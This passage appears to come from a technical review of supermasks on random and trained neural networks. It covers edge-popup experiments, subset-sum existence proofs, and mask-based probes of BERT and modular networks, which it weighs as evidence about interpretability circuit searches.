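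Ramanujan and colleagues tested edge-popup on CIFAR-10 with the same three convolutional networks and a deeper one, Conv8, keeping 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the weights. Accuracy was worst near the two ends and best between 30 and 70%. A network that keeps all its weights is still a random network, and one that keeps almost none has too few weights to perform well. Ramanujan and colleagues also explain the middle range by counting subnetworks. A layer of 100 weights has about $10^{29}$ subnetworks that keep 50 weights but only about $10^{13}$ that keep 10. This count includes all subnetworks, not just the good ones, so the argument is suggestive at most, but the accuracy pattern has held up in other experiments.

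As the networks got deeper or wider, the subnetworks caught up with the fully trained versions in accuracy. In a wide enough Conv6, a subnetwork with half of the random weights did as well as the whole network after training. The gain from width could come from wider networks leaving more weights in the subnetwork, but widening Conv4 while holding the number of kept weights fixed still raised accuracy. A bigger random network offers more candidates for each place in the subnetwork, and the search makes use of them.

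The distribution of the random weights also mattered a great deal. The best results came from constants with random signs, this time of size $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. With 512 inputs, every weight is +0.0625 or −0.0625. Accuracy fell sharply when Ramanujan and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution narrower by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. A mask can't correct a bad scale by adjusting the weights, as ordinary training can.

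Ramanujan and colleagues then tested edge-popup on ImageNet, a much harder dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. In their main result, edge-popup kept 30% of the random weights in Wide ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 69 million weights. The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3% of the test images correctly. They also trained ResNet-34, a smaller classifier with 21.8 million weights, in the ordinary way, and it got 73.3% too.

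The comparison with ResNet-34 accounts for the number of weights in the finished network, but not for how many values the optimizer adjusted. The search learned one score for each of the 69 million random weights, more than three times the number of weights in ResNet-34. A trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%, nearly five points more than the subnetwork. The gap is wider for the ordinary ResNet-50, where the subnetwork reaches 68.6% and the trained network 76.1%. The subnetwork's accuracy also depends heavily on using signed constants as weights. With weights from a normal distribution, the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork reached only 67.95%.

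Ramanujan and colleagues also tested whether their subnetworks were good starting points for training. After their weights were trained, the ResNet-50 subnetworks reached 73.6% to 73.7% accuracy, while a subnetwork that kept a random 30% of the weights reached 73.5%. For Wide ResNet-50, the figures were about 76.9% and 76.5%. The wiring that the mask selects is therefore hardly better than random wiring once the weights are trained. Edge-popup finds a mask that fits a particular set of random weights.

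Several groups have since changed what the optimizer may do with a random weight. According to *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024), Koster and colleagues added a third mask value, −1, which flips the weight's sign. This makes sense given how much signs mattered in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. *Slot Machines* (2021) keeps every connection and picks its weight from several random values. *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (2022) studies how well masks work when the random weights take only a few distinct values.

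### Language and transformers

Most circuit research concerns transformers, but there is less evidence for them. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied the edge-popup rule to translation transformers with six layers that read the source sentence and six that write the translation. They drew random weights for a single layer and reused them throughout the network, so the layers differed only in their masks. On a small German-to-English task (129,000 training sentences), this did about as well as using separate random weights in every layer.

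BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human translations. On the small task, a masked random network scored 29.45 and a trained transformer 34.66. On a larger English-to-German task with 4.5 million sentences, the masked network scored 17.29 and the trained transformer 27.51. The masked network thus scored 85% as high as the trained transformer on the first task and 63% as high on the second.

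The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 98% and 92%, from a different set-up in which Shen and colleagues doubled the width of the network and took the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, from a trained model. The rest of the network was random and masked, but a transformer with trained embeddings doesn't count as untrained here, because the embeddings already contain a good deal of information about which words go together. Trained embeddings without the extra width gave 89% and 74%. Doubling the depth instead of the width gave about 90% and 79%.

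They repeated the experiment, again with trained embeddings, on two English-language tasks. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. In MNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best subnetworks kept 70% of the weights and reached 79% of a trained model's accuracy on QQP and 91% on MNLI. The QQP figure is less impressive than it looks, because there are only two possible answers and always giving the more common one is right at least half of the time.

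In the most recent experiment on language models, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025, *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*) ran edge-popup on untrained GPT-2 models of three sizes (a four-layer "mini" version, small and medium). They learned masks that keep 30% of the weights, using Wikipedia articles. The masked networks had to predict the next token, the same task GPT-2 is normally trained on.

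The subnetworks came close to trained models in loss only after Otsuka and colleagues multiplied the random query and key weights by $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the length of a head's query and key vectors. In GPT-2 small, $n$ is 64, so the factor is about 2.8. Scaling both the queries and the keys by this factor multiplies the score between them by $\sqrt n$, or 8, which cancels the transformer's usual division by $\sqrt n$. Without this change, the scores from small random weights are probably so close to zero that each head spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and a mask can do little to change that. Smaller and larger factors both gave a higher loss in all three models.

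The factor came from a proof that pruned random attention heads can imitate arbitrary ones. It also helped in practice, which is some evidence that the proof is relevant, though the proof leaves out the normalization layers that GPT-2 has. Of the experiments so far, this one uses networks closest to those that circuit researchers study. But it measures overall loss on text, so it doesn't show whether the masked models can do specific tasks that a trained GPT-2 can, such as picking the right name in a sentence about Mary and John.

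Training a small part of a random transformer can also make it useful, without a mask. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) freezes the random middle layers and trains only the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the last, which turns vectors into predictions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, random transformers of this kind solve toy tasks accurately when they are wide enough. So an optimizer can get a random transformer to perform a task by changing only how tokens are fed in and how the output is read.

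### How sparse a supermask can be

Most of these subnetworks keep between 30 and 70% of the weights, whereas a circuit is supposed to be a small part of a network. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and the search in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* removes about 98% of the edges.

Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, show how the accuracy of edge-popup falls as the mask gets sparser. Their network has about 334,000 weights and sorts small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset into ten classes. They learned the masks from 5,000 pictures. With 90% of the weights removed, the masked random network reached 77.7% accuracy. With 95% removed, it reached 60.6%, about six times the accuracy of guessing. A random mask of either size did no better than chance.

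Edge-popup was also very sensitive to how many weights each layer kept. Christopherson and colleagues tried many settings, including some that kept different shares of the weights in different layers. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, and the best settings kept far more than a tenth of the weights. When edge-popup does poorly at high sparsity, the network may therefore still contain a good subnetwork of that size that the search failed to find.

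Their own method, double-scoring, tries to remove the need for this choice. It gives every layer a second set of dummy scores that don't belong to any weight. Real and dummy scores compete for a fixed number of places, so a layer that needs few weights can fill its places with dummies. With a target of 90% sparsity, the method reached 82.7% accuracy, five points above edge-popup, but it removed only 81.3% of the weights. With a target of 95%, it removed 90.0% and reached 78.0%, practically the same as edge-popup's 77.7% at 90% sparsity. The five-point gain therefore came largely from keeping more weights. The method's advantage is that it matches edge-popup without a search over settings and with little variation from run to run.

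Masks that come from training did surprisingly well when most weights were removed. Movement pruning deletes weights while training the others, which produces both a mask and a trained network. Christopherson and colleagues applied the mask alone, without the trained weights, to the original random weights, much as Zhou and colleagues had done. With 95% of the weights removed, the masked network reached 71.9%, compared with 60.6% for edge-popup, which learns a mask directly.

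Supermasks get worse in the range where circuits begin, but this doesn't rule out masks creating circuits, because the tasks are very different. Choosing between two names, or between a single and a double quotation mark, takes much less computation than sorting clothes into ten classes. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has nine edges, each of them a single weight, while the clothing network that got 60.6% still had almost 17,000 weights. None of the mask experiments on random networks described here used a task as narrow as the string task, so they don't show how few random weights would be enough for it.

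The percentage of weights kept is also a poor guide to how much freedom the search has. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same number of weights in wider networks, and accuracy rose even though the share kept fell. A large network can also have far more very sparse masks than a small network has masks of any size. The clothing network has $2^{334{,}000}$ masks in total. Cao and colleagues searched over 42 million weights of BERT, and about $2^{6{,}000{,}000}$ masks keep only 2% of those. Only a few of these masks will solve a given task, but the same is true of the clothing network, where the search succeeded.

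The kind of component a mask removes may matter more. The masks in these experiments remove individual weights, and *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) notes that most proofs that good random subnetworks exist rely on this too. A mask over heads must keep or drop an entire head, about 200,000 weights in GPT-2 small, so it has far fewer ways to build something new. Masks over edges or neurons fall somewhere in between. Accuracy on broad tasks like image classification and translation doesn't show how much a particular circuit search could build from random weights, so some interpretability researchers have run their searches on untrained copies of the networks they study.

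## Why random weights contain task-solving subnetworks

Masks can turn untrained networks into good image classifiers and passable translators, even though the weights of an untrained network carry no information about any task. This works partly because a mask can choose from so many subnetworks. It also works because a network adds up signals, so a few random weights together can approximate almost any weight that training could have produced.

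### The counting argument

Take a trained network that performs a task and a much wider network with random weights. Pick one subnetwork of the random network that has the same shape as the trained one. Let $q$ be the probability that its weights happen to be close enough to the trained weights to give the same accuracy. If the random network contains $S$ such subnetworks, the probability that all of them fail is about

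$$(1-q)^S .$$

Ramanujan and colleagues use this formula to explain why they expected their search to succeed. The probability $q$ is tiny but stays the same as the random network gets wider, while $S$ grows very quickly. With $q = 10^{-12}$ and $S = 10^{13}$, the chance of total failure is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

The formula treats the subnetworks as independent tries, but they share weights. Two subnetworks of a thousand weights that differ in a single weight nearly always fail together, because they share the other 999. The average number of successes is still $qS$, but a few random networks may contain thousands of good subnetworks while the others contain none. A large $qS$ alone therefore doesn't make success likely in any particular network.

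A random network $k$ times wider than the trained one contains $k$ side-by-side subnetworks that share no weights and are therefore independent. If each one works with probability $q$, they all fail with probability $(1-q)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. So the argument holds for infinitely wide networks, the case for which Ramanujan and colleagues put it forward, but it doesn't give a useful size for finite ones. Suppose the trained network has 100 weights, each random weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each has to land within 0.01 of its target. One weight does so with probability 0.01, so all 100 do with probability $10^{-200}$, and the random network would have to be about $10^{200}$ times wider.

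*Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) rephrases the argument one neuron at a time. For each target neuron, working from the inputs towards the outputs, the procedure draws random neurons until one computes nearly the same function, then deletes the rest. If the 100 weights belong to ten neurons with ten inputs each, a random neuron matches its target with probability $10^{-20}$. This is still far too small to be practical, but much larger than the $10^{-200}$ for matching all 100 weights at once. Matching one weight at a time takes far fewer draws, since 460 random draws give a 99% chance that at least one lies within 0.01 of the target.

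### Extra layers give the mask a choice

A mask can't match a target network's weights one at a time in an ordinary random network, because only one random weight connects any two neurons in neighbouring layers, and the mask can only keep or delete it. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) get round this by giving the random network twice as many layers as the target network. Each neuron in an added layer provides another path between the layers on either side. Each path has two random weights, $W$ into the added neuron and $u$ out of it.

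The neurons replace negative sums with zero, a function called ReLU, so one path can handle either positive or negative inputs but not both. Malach and colleagues use two paths and the identity

$$wx = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx).$$

To imitate a weight of 0.5, the mask keeps two paths between the input and the output and deletes the rest. One has $W$ near 0.5 and $u$ near 1, and delivers about $0.5x$ when $x$ is positive. The other has $W$ near −0.5 and $u$ near −1, and delivers about $0.5x$ when $x$ is negative.

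Their theorem concerns a target network $F$ with $l$ layers. None of its weight matrices may lengthen a vector, and no weight may exceed one divided by the square root of the number of inputs to its layer. The random network has $2l$ layers, with weights drawn evenly from the interval between −1 and 1. Its width is polynomial in the width and depth of the target, the number of inputs, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it contains a subnetwork $\tilde G$ such that

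$$\sup_{\|x\|\le 1} \big|\tilde G(x) - F(x)\big| \le \epsilon ,$$

which means that the two networks differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every input vector of length 1 or less. The subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

The polynomial in this proof can be very large. Orseau and colleagues quote an explicit formula from the proof for targets with few non-zero weights. For a target with two layers of ten neurons, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 27 billion neurons in each added layer. In contrast, the ImageNet experiment needed only about three times as many random weights as the trained network it matched.

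### Adding up random weights

Malach and colleagues' mask looks for a single good path for each sign and throws the rest away. But the neuron at the end of the paths adds up everything that arrives, so several poor paths can make a good one. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, explain this with a stripped-down network that has one input $x$, no ReLU, and $n$ parallel paths with random weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$. If $K$ is the set of paths that the mask keeps, the output is

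$$\Big(\sum_{i \in K} a_i\Big)\, x .$$

The masked network can therefore approximate a weight $w$ whenever some subset of the random numbers adds up to nearly $w$. Finding such a subset is the subset-sum problem from computer science.

A mask that can keep or drop each of the random values 0.81, −0.52, 0.29, −0.44 and 0.11 can approximate many targets with the sum of the values it keeps. For a target of 0.37, the closest single value is 0.29, but 0.81 and −0.44 add up to exactly 0.37. For a target of 0.60, the mask can keep 0.81, −0.52 and 0.29, which add up to 0.58. The 32 possible choices produce 28 different sums, because 0.81 and −0.52 happen to add up to 0.29, so some choices give the same sum. Every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.055 of one of these sums, whereas some would be 0.22 away if the mask could keep at most one value.

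Each additional random value doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset can be kept as it is or extended with the new value. So $n$ values have $2^n$ subsets, whose sums all lie in an interval no longer than $n$. The average gap between neighbouring sums is therefore at most about $n/2^n$, which is 0.16 for five values, 0.01 for ten and 0.00002 for twenty. The average gap between the individual values shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$.

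A small average gap doesn't guarantee that every target has a sum nearby. The sums share terms, just as the subnetworks in the counting argument share weights, so they could bunch together and leave holes. George Lueker proved in 1998 that this is unlikely. Draw $n$ numbers evenly from between −1 and 1, where

$$n \ge C \log\frac{2}{\min(\epsilon,\delta)}$$

and $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within $\epsilon$ of the sum of some subset. Put the other way round, the error shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

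In a whole ReLU network, each path's weight is the product of two random numbers, and positive and negative inputs again need separate paths. These products are not uniformly distributed, but Pensia and colleagues show that their distribution contains a uniform component, which is enough for Lueker's theorem. The mask gives each input its own block of added neurons by deleting those neurons' connections to all other inputs. For each output neuron, the mask then keeps a subset of the paths from every block. Because all the outputs use the same blocks, the added layer only has to be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor.

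For a target whose $l$ layers all have width $d$, Pensia and colleagues' theorem requires a random network with $2l$ layers, in which the added layers have width

$$C\, d \log\frac{d^2\, l}{\min(\epsilon,\delta)} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this random network contains a subnetwork within $\epsilon$ of *every* target of that shape whose weight matrices don't lengthen vectors. For the target with two layers of ten neurons, the width is 99 times $C$ instead of 27 billion. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it only describes how the width grows and can't be used to choose the width of an actual network.

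The most important point for circuit research is that one random network, drawn before anyone has chosen a task, contains close copies of every network of a given size. These include a good digit classifier and a network that gets every digit wrong, and the mask determines which one appears.

Orseau and colleagues reached a logarithmic bound at the same time by a different route, using the binary digits of the target weight. For example, 0.37 is close to 1/4 + 1/8, so the mask keeps neurons that carry about 1/4 and about 1/8. They draw the random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero, because a uniform one rarely produces very small values. Since no random neuron carries exactly 1/4, the proof uses powers of 2/3, which leave more room for error. The number of random neurons for each target weight grows only with the logarithm of the target network's size and of $1/\epsilon$.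 They also drop the most restrictive of Malach and colleagues' assumptions, but in exchange this number grows in proportion to the target's depth. According to Pensia and colleagues, the resulting network is wider than theirs by a factor of $d$.

These proofs don't explain the most accurate supermasks. Lueker's theorem extends to normally distributed weights, but not to the signed constants that gave Zhou et al. and Ramanujan et al. their highest accuracies. For example, five weights that are each +0.5 or −0.5 have 32 subsets but only six different sums. A mask over signed constants probably gets its variety from choosing which inputs each neuron combines.

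### Attention heads

An attention head seems to have no room for an added layer. Its query matrix is a single matrix of random weights, and a mask can't turn it into an arbitrary matrix. Otsuka and colleagues found that the head needs no added layer, because the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ only affect where the head attends through their product. Leaving out a constant factor, the score between the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is

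$$x_i^\top\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_j .$$

Each entry of the query-key product is a sum over the head's internal dimensions, where each term is one random query weight times one random key weight. The masks on the two matrices determine which terms stay in the sum, so choosing the masks is again a subset-sum problem. The same argument works for the product of the value and output matrices.

The theorem takes any target attention layer with $H$ heads whose weight matrices don't lengthen vectors. The inputs have $d$ entries, and $\alpha$ is a bound on their size that must be at least $\sqrt d$. If the outputs also have $d$ entries, the random layer needs these widths for keys and values in each head:

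$$n_K \ge C d \log\frac{8H\alpha^3 d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}, \qquad n_V \ge C d \log\frac{2H\alpha d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}.$$

With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, some mask then brings the random layer's output within $\epsilon$ of the target's at every position. This requires the query and key weights to have the larger scale described above, $n_K^{1/4}$. The length of the text doesn't matter, because the head takes a weighted average of the tokens, and small errors in the scores shift that average only slightly, however many tokens there are.

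These widths are far larger than those of real models. With GPT-2 small's 12 heads and 768 input entries, the smallest permitted $\alpha$ and an error of 0.1, $n_K$ is about 20,600 times $C$, while a head in GPT-2 small has 64 key dimensions. The theorem applies to every possible target head, and the heads that language models use may be much easier to imitate, but it gives no guarantee for a random GPT-2 of the actual size. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers without normalization layers, where the required width also grows with the number of blocks, up to quadratically.

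They tested the theorem on a small problem: estimating the speed of a point moving round a circle at constant speed, given a series of its positions. They used a subset-sum solver, not gradient descent, to choose masks for 100 random single-head layers so that each would imitate a trained one. The average error was close to $0.8\,e^{-0.06\,n_K}$, so it fell tenfold for every 38 dimensions added. The error didn't keep growing with longer inputs. Stacking several blocks raised it but left the rate of decrease the same. The exponential decrease matches the theorem's prediction, but each position had only two coordinates. If the rate scales with input dimension as in the theorem, the decrease would be 384 times slower at GPT-2 small's input dimension.

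### How much a mask can store

We can also read the proofs as statements about information. A mask with $n$ free switches has $2^n$ settings, so choosing one stores up to $n$ bits. In a random network, these bits are the only part of the result that depends on the task, since the weights were fixed before the search began. The optimizer uses the task data to choose the bits.

Pensia and colleagues use this limit to show that their logarithmic factor is nearly unavoidable for shallow networks. Consider all linear functions from $d$ inputs to $d$ outputs that don't lengthen vectors, and choose a set of them in which any two differ by more than $2\epsilon$. The set can have at least $(1/2\epsilon)^{d^2}$ members, and a masked network can be within $\epsilon$ of only one of them. A random network with $m$ weights has at most $2^m$ masks. If it is to contain a good copy of each function with a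 probability of at least one half, then

$$m > d^2 \log_2\frac{1}{2\epsilon} - 1 .$$

For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the random network needs more than 331 weights to approximate a function with 100 weights, because each target weight has to be specified to about 3.3 bits and each choice to keep or remove a random weight supplies at most one bit.

Capacity is an upper limit, because different masks can produce the same function, just as the 32 subsets above give only 28 sums. A fixed sparsity lowers it. A mask that keeps 30% of the weights stores up to 0.88 bits per weight in the network, and one that keeps 2% stores up to 0.14. But the sparser mask stores more per kept weight, about 7 bits compared with 3, because each kept weight is chosen from more candidates. Even a mask that keeps nine weights out of a million can store 161 bits.

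These limits exceed what many tasks require. The clothing classifier that Christopherson and colleagues masked had 334,000 weights, and a mask that removes 95% of them can store up to about 96,000 bits. The correct labels for all 5,000 training pictures take about 16,600 bits, so the mask had room for every label several times over. A mask with this much capacity can still learn something more general than a list of answers, as Zhou and colleagues' masks did, since their accuracies were measured on test images. A mask on a trained network has the same capacity, but the trained weights also hold information about the task.

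### From existence to actual searches

These theorems all show that a good mask exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding the best mask for every task. Such an algorithm would also find the best small network for any task, which is hard in general. Ordinary training has the same worst case and usually works anyway, so the hardness result gives little reason to expect mask searches to fail.

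Pensia and colleagues built one network from subset sums. They trained a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, then used a solver to approximate each of its 397,000 weights by the sum of a subset chosen from about 21 random values. The resulting network kept the original accuracy of 97.19%, but the computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The solver also had the trained weights as targets, which a mask search doesn't have. When Pensia and colleagues used edge-popup instead, networks with about the same number of weights but different wiring reached different accuracies. The result of a search therefore depends on the search method and the wiring as well as on the number of masks available.

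The theorems also don't show that a very sparse mask is enough in a network of ordinary size. In Malach and colleagues' construction, the mask removes almost everything, but only because the random network is enormous. Constructions based on subset sums need a smaller random network but keep a larger fraction of its weights. In the digit experiment, about nine random values stood in for each trained weight. Neither construction shows that 2% of a modest random network can perform a given task, and a circuit with nine edges is too small to build even a few weights this way. It would have to rely on a handful of random weights that are already about right.

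Masking individual weights is more powerful than masking whole neurons. When a mask removes whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer, each remaining neuron keeps all its random incoming weights, so the mask can only choose among random features of the input. Malach and colleagues prove that this is as powerful as training only the output weights of a random network, provided the masked network is large enough. Random features can represent some useful functions, but earlier work had shown that they can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. The number of features or the size of the output weights has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, a limitation that masks over individual weights don't have.

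*Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) finds, as its title indicates, that coarse masks can work in convolutional networks that are large enough. "Structured" means that the mask removes weights in whole groups. But in a circuit search the network's size is fixed, so only experiments can show how much of a circuit a coarse mask can create in an existing language model.

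## Weight and neuron masks on trained networks, with the untrained control

A researcher can measure how much of a masked network's performance comes from the search itself by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the scores. The copy is untrained, so its performance comes from the mask and any other part trained with it. Several studies of trained networks include this control, and the trained network doesn't always score higher.

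### Masks as probes of BERT

Cao and colleagues wanted to know what BERT learns about grammar from ordinary text. Researchers usually study this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a word is a noun. High accuracy suggests that the activations carry this information, but a large enough probe can also learn the task itself from its training examples. Cao and colleagues replaced the probe's hidden layer with a mask on BERT, using the hard concrete method described above. They expected the mask to learn less on its own because it can only delete weights.

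They used three tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the network labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In dependency parsing, it finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation. For instance, in "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject. In named entity recognition, it marks the names of people, places and organizations.

The control used two reset copies of BERT. One kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above, and the other had random weights throughout. The table gives scores in per cent for masks with one switch per neuron, for a classifier with one hidden layer, and for fine-tuning, which trains all of BERT's weights on the task.

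| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | Classifier | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | Classifier | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Entities | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
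| | Classifier | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

With random layers, the mask lost 33 points on parsing and 20 on entities, but only 6 on tagging. Cao and colleagues expected the tagging score to stay high. The trained embeddings still carry information about individual words, and many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so a tagger that ignores context can be right most of the time. The tagging score of 87.53 is therefore not evidence that the mask built a tagger from random layers, since it may come mostly from the embeddings.

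Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are better than classifiers at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning a task on their own. The table supports the first claim on all three tasks, but the evidence for the second is mixed. On the fully random BERT, the mask scored 22 points below the classifier on entities and 3 points below it on parsing. On the random copy with trained embeddings, the two were about level on parsing and entities. On tagging, the mask beat the classifier on both random copies.

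The masks also kept weights in different places in trained and random layers. Cao and colleagues pruned as many weights as they could while staying within 10% of fine-tuning's accuracy, then counted the weights left in each layer's attention heads. In the trained BERT, the tagging subnetwork sat in the lowest layers, the parsing subnetwork higher up and the entity subnetwork higher still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. In the BERT with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly across layers. For tagging, this difference is better evidence than the six-point gap in accuracy, because an even spread is what one would expect if no layer were special.

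### What else was trained, and how many switches there were

Cao and colleagues trained an output layer together with every mask, on both the trained BERT and the random copies. For tagging, this is a single layer that turns BERT's 768 activations for a word into one score per tag. With 17 tags, it would have about 13,000 adjustable weights. Even a fully random BERT gives each token its own vector, so the output layer can learn which vectors belong to nouns. That probably explains much of the 71.53. The table has no row for an output layer on an unmasked BERT, so it doesn't separate the mask's contribution from the output layer's.

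Béna and Goodman (2021) had an extreme form of the same problem in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built networks from two groups of 100 recurrent neurons, gave each group a picture of a digit, and tested whether each group specialized in its own digit. Retraining the layer that reads the answer from a group gave excellent results even when the group's own weights were random, so the score did not measure what training had done. They solved this by passing each group's output through five neurons, which can carry the identity of a digit but not much of the picture.

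They also learned masks with edge-popup, keeping 5% of the weights, and measured specialization by the share of kept weights in each group. As a control, they learned masks on untrained networks, and they report that the masks did substantially better on trained ones. Three measures of specialization, including the one based on masks, rose together as the connections between the groups became sparser, which is some evidence that the masks reflect something about the networks and not only the search.

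The complexity of a "subtractive" probe also depends on whether its switches control neurons or single weights. Cao and colleagues compare probes by the bits needed to write down their parameters. At one bit per switch, a neuron mask on BERT takes 55,296 bits and a weight mask about 42.5 million. The classifier has about 1.2 million parameters, which take 1.2 million bits at one bit each or 38 million at 32 bits each, the two precisions that Cao and colleagues consider. A neuron mask is therefore much simpler than the classifier, but a weight mask is more complex even at 32 bits per classifier parameter.

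All the scores in the table come from neuron masks. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the switches only on the trained BERT, so their control doesn't show how well a weight mask would do on a random BERT. It would probably do better than the neuron mask, since masking single weights can build functions that masking whole neurons can't.

At the other extreme, masks with only 72 switches, one per matrix, still did well on tagging and parsing with the trained BERT. Such a mask can store at most 72 bits, far too little to hold the rules of English syntax, so the ability to parse must come from BERT's weights, the output layer or both. Coarse switches protect against circuits that the mask creates, but they locate the ability in the network much less precisely.

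### Masks for parts of a task

BERT was not trained on grammar labels. Other researchers have masked networks on part of the task they were trained for, which makes it more plausible that a mechanism exists. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked whether networks split their work into separate, reusable parts. They trained a network on a full task, froze it, and learned a mask over its weights for one part of the task. The masks contained only zeros and ones, even during the search, so no weight was rescaled. They set the sparsity penalty by learning a mask for the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

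One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and the two overlapped mostly in the input and output layers. With the addition mask, a feedforward network (one that passes its input straight through a series of layers) got every sum right and every product wrong. It tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The intact network was nearly perfect at both operations. So a masked network can behave quite differently from the intact one on inputs outside those used to find the mask, even when the mask has probably isolated a real part of the network.

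In another experiment, networks had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, at once, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, although one adder could have computed both. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask for $a+b$, deleting the weights it had kept. The accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, fell to 2% on $a+b$ and stayed at 100% on $c+d$. A feedforward network got 20% on $a+b$ and 94% on $c+d$. To check that their method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

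Csordás and colleagues also concluded, more ambitiously, that their networks use separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. They trained networks on all kinds of commands from the SCAN dataset, such as "jump twice", which the network translates into "JUMP JUMP". They then learned masks on selections that left out certain combinations, or the longest outputs, but still contained enough information to infer all the rules. The masked networks failed on much of what the selections left out, although the full networks had learned it. An experiment on mathematics problems, with masks learned on easy problems and tested on hard ones, gave a similar result.

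This inference is sensitive to the supermask problem. Suppose a network follows general rules, but some of its weights can be made into a shortcut that works only on the selected commands. A sparsity penalty will favor the shortcut if it needs fewer weights, and the masked network will fail on the other commands, as Csordás and colleagues observed. The failure would then come from the mask, not from how the network solves the task.

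The image experiment is less exposed to this problem because it concerns the weights the search deleted. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, but kept the output layer's connections to that class. In a small convolutional network, performance on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while the other classes hardly changed. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100% for some classes. Without the weights needed only for airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

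### Masking half of the layers

In an appendix to *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues discuss Zhou and colleagues' supermasks and ask whether masking changes the operation that a network performs. They tested this on several of their trained networks rather than with the untrained control. They applied each network's finished mask to only about half of its layers, either those near the input or those near the output, and left the other layers unmasked.

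If a mask had assembled a new computation, the masked half would exchange signals with the intact half in a form that the intact half never learned to use, and accuracy should collapse. In nearly all the networks, accuracy dropped only a little. It fell further only in a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 units that computed two sums, and only when the mask covered the early layers. Even then, accuracy was far above the 1 in 10,000 expected by chance, and a version with 800 units per layer behaved like the other networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network adds up several parallel pathways, and that masking only the early layers cuts some of them in half.

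Both versions of the test are needed. In the imagined network, node C closes strings while node B keeps node A silent. Suppose all three nodes lie in early layers, and a mask removes B and C but keeps A. With only the early layers masked, A becomes active, the intact later layers turn its signal into the right quotation mark, and the circuit that the mask created passes. With only the later layers masked, B and C run normally and A stays silent. The network then fails, because the sparsity penalty has probably removed the weights that carry C's signal to the output, which the finished subnetwork doesn't use. The networks that Csordás and colleagues tested passed both versions with few exceptions, which is fairly strong evidence that their masks mostly selected computations that the networks already performed.

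They offer three reasons why their result differs from Zhou and colleagues'. First, training tunes a network's subnetworks to the task, so the trained network probably contains fewer subnetworks that do something radically different. Second, they learned the masks on part of the network's own training data, where the best strategy is to select the subnetwork that already works. Third, Zhou and colleagues' supermasks got worse as tasks got harder, and some of the tasks here were much harder than recognizing digits.

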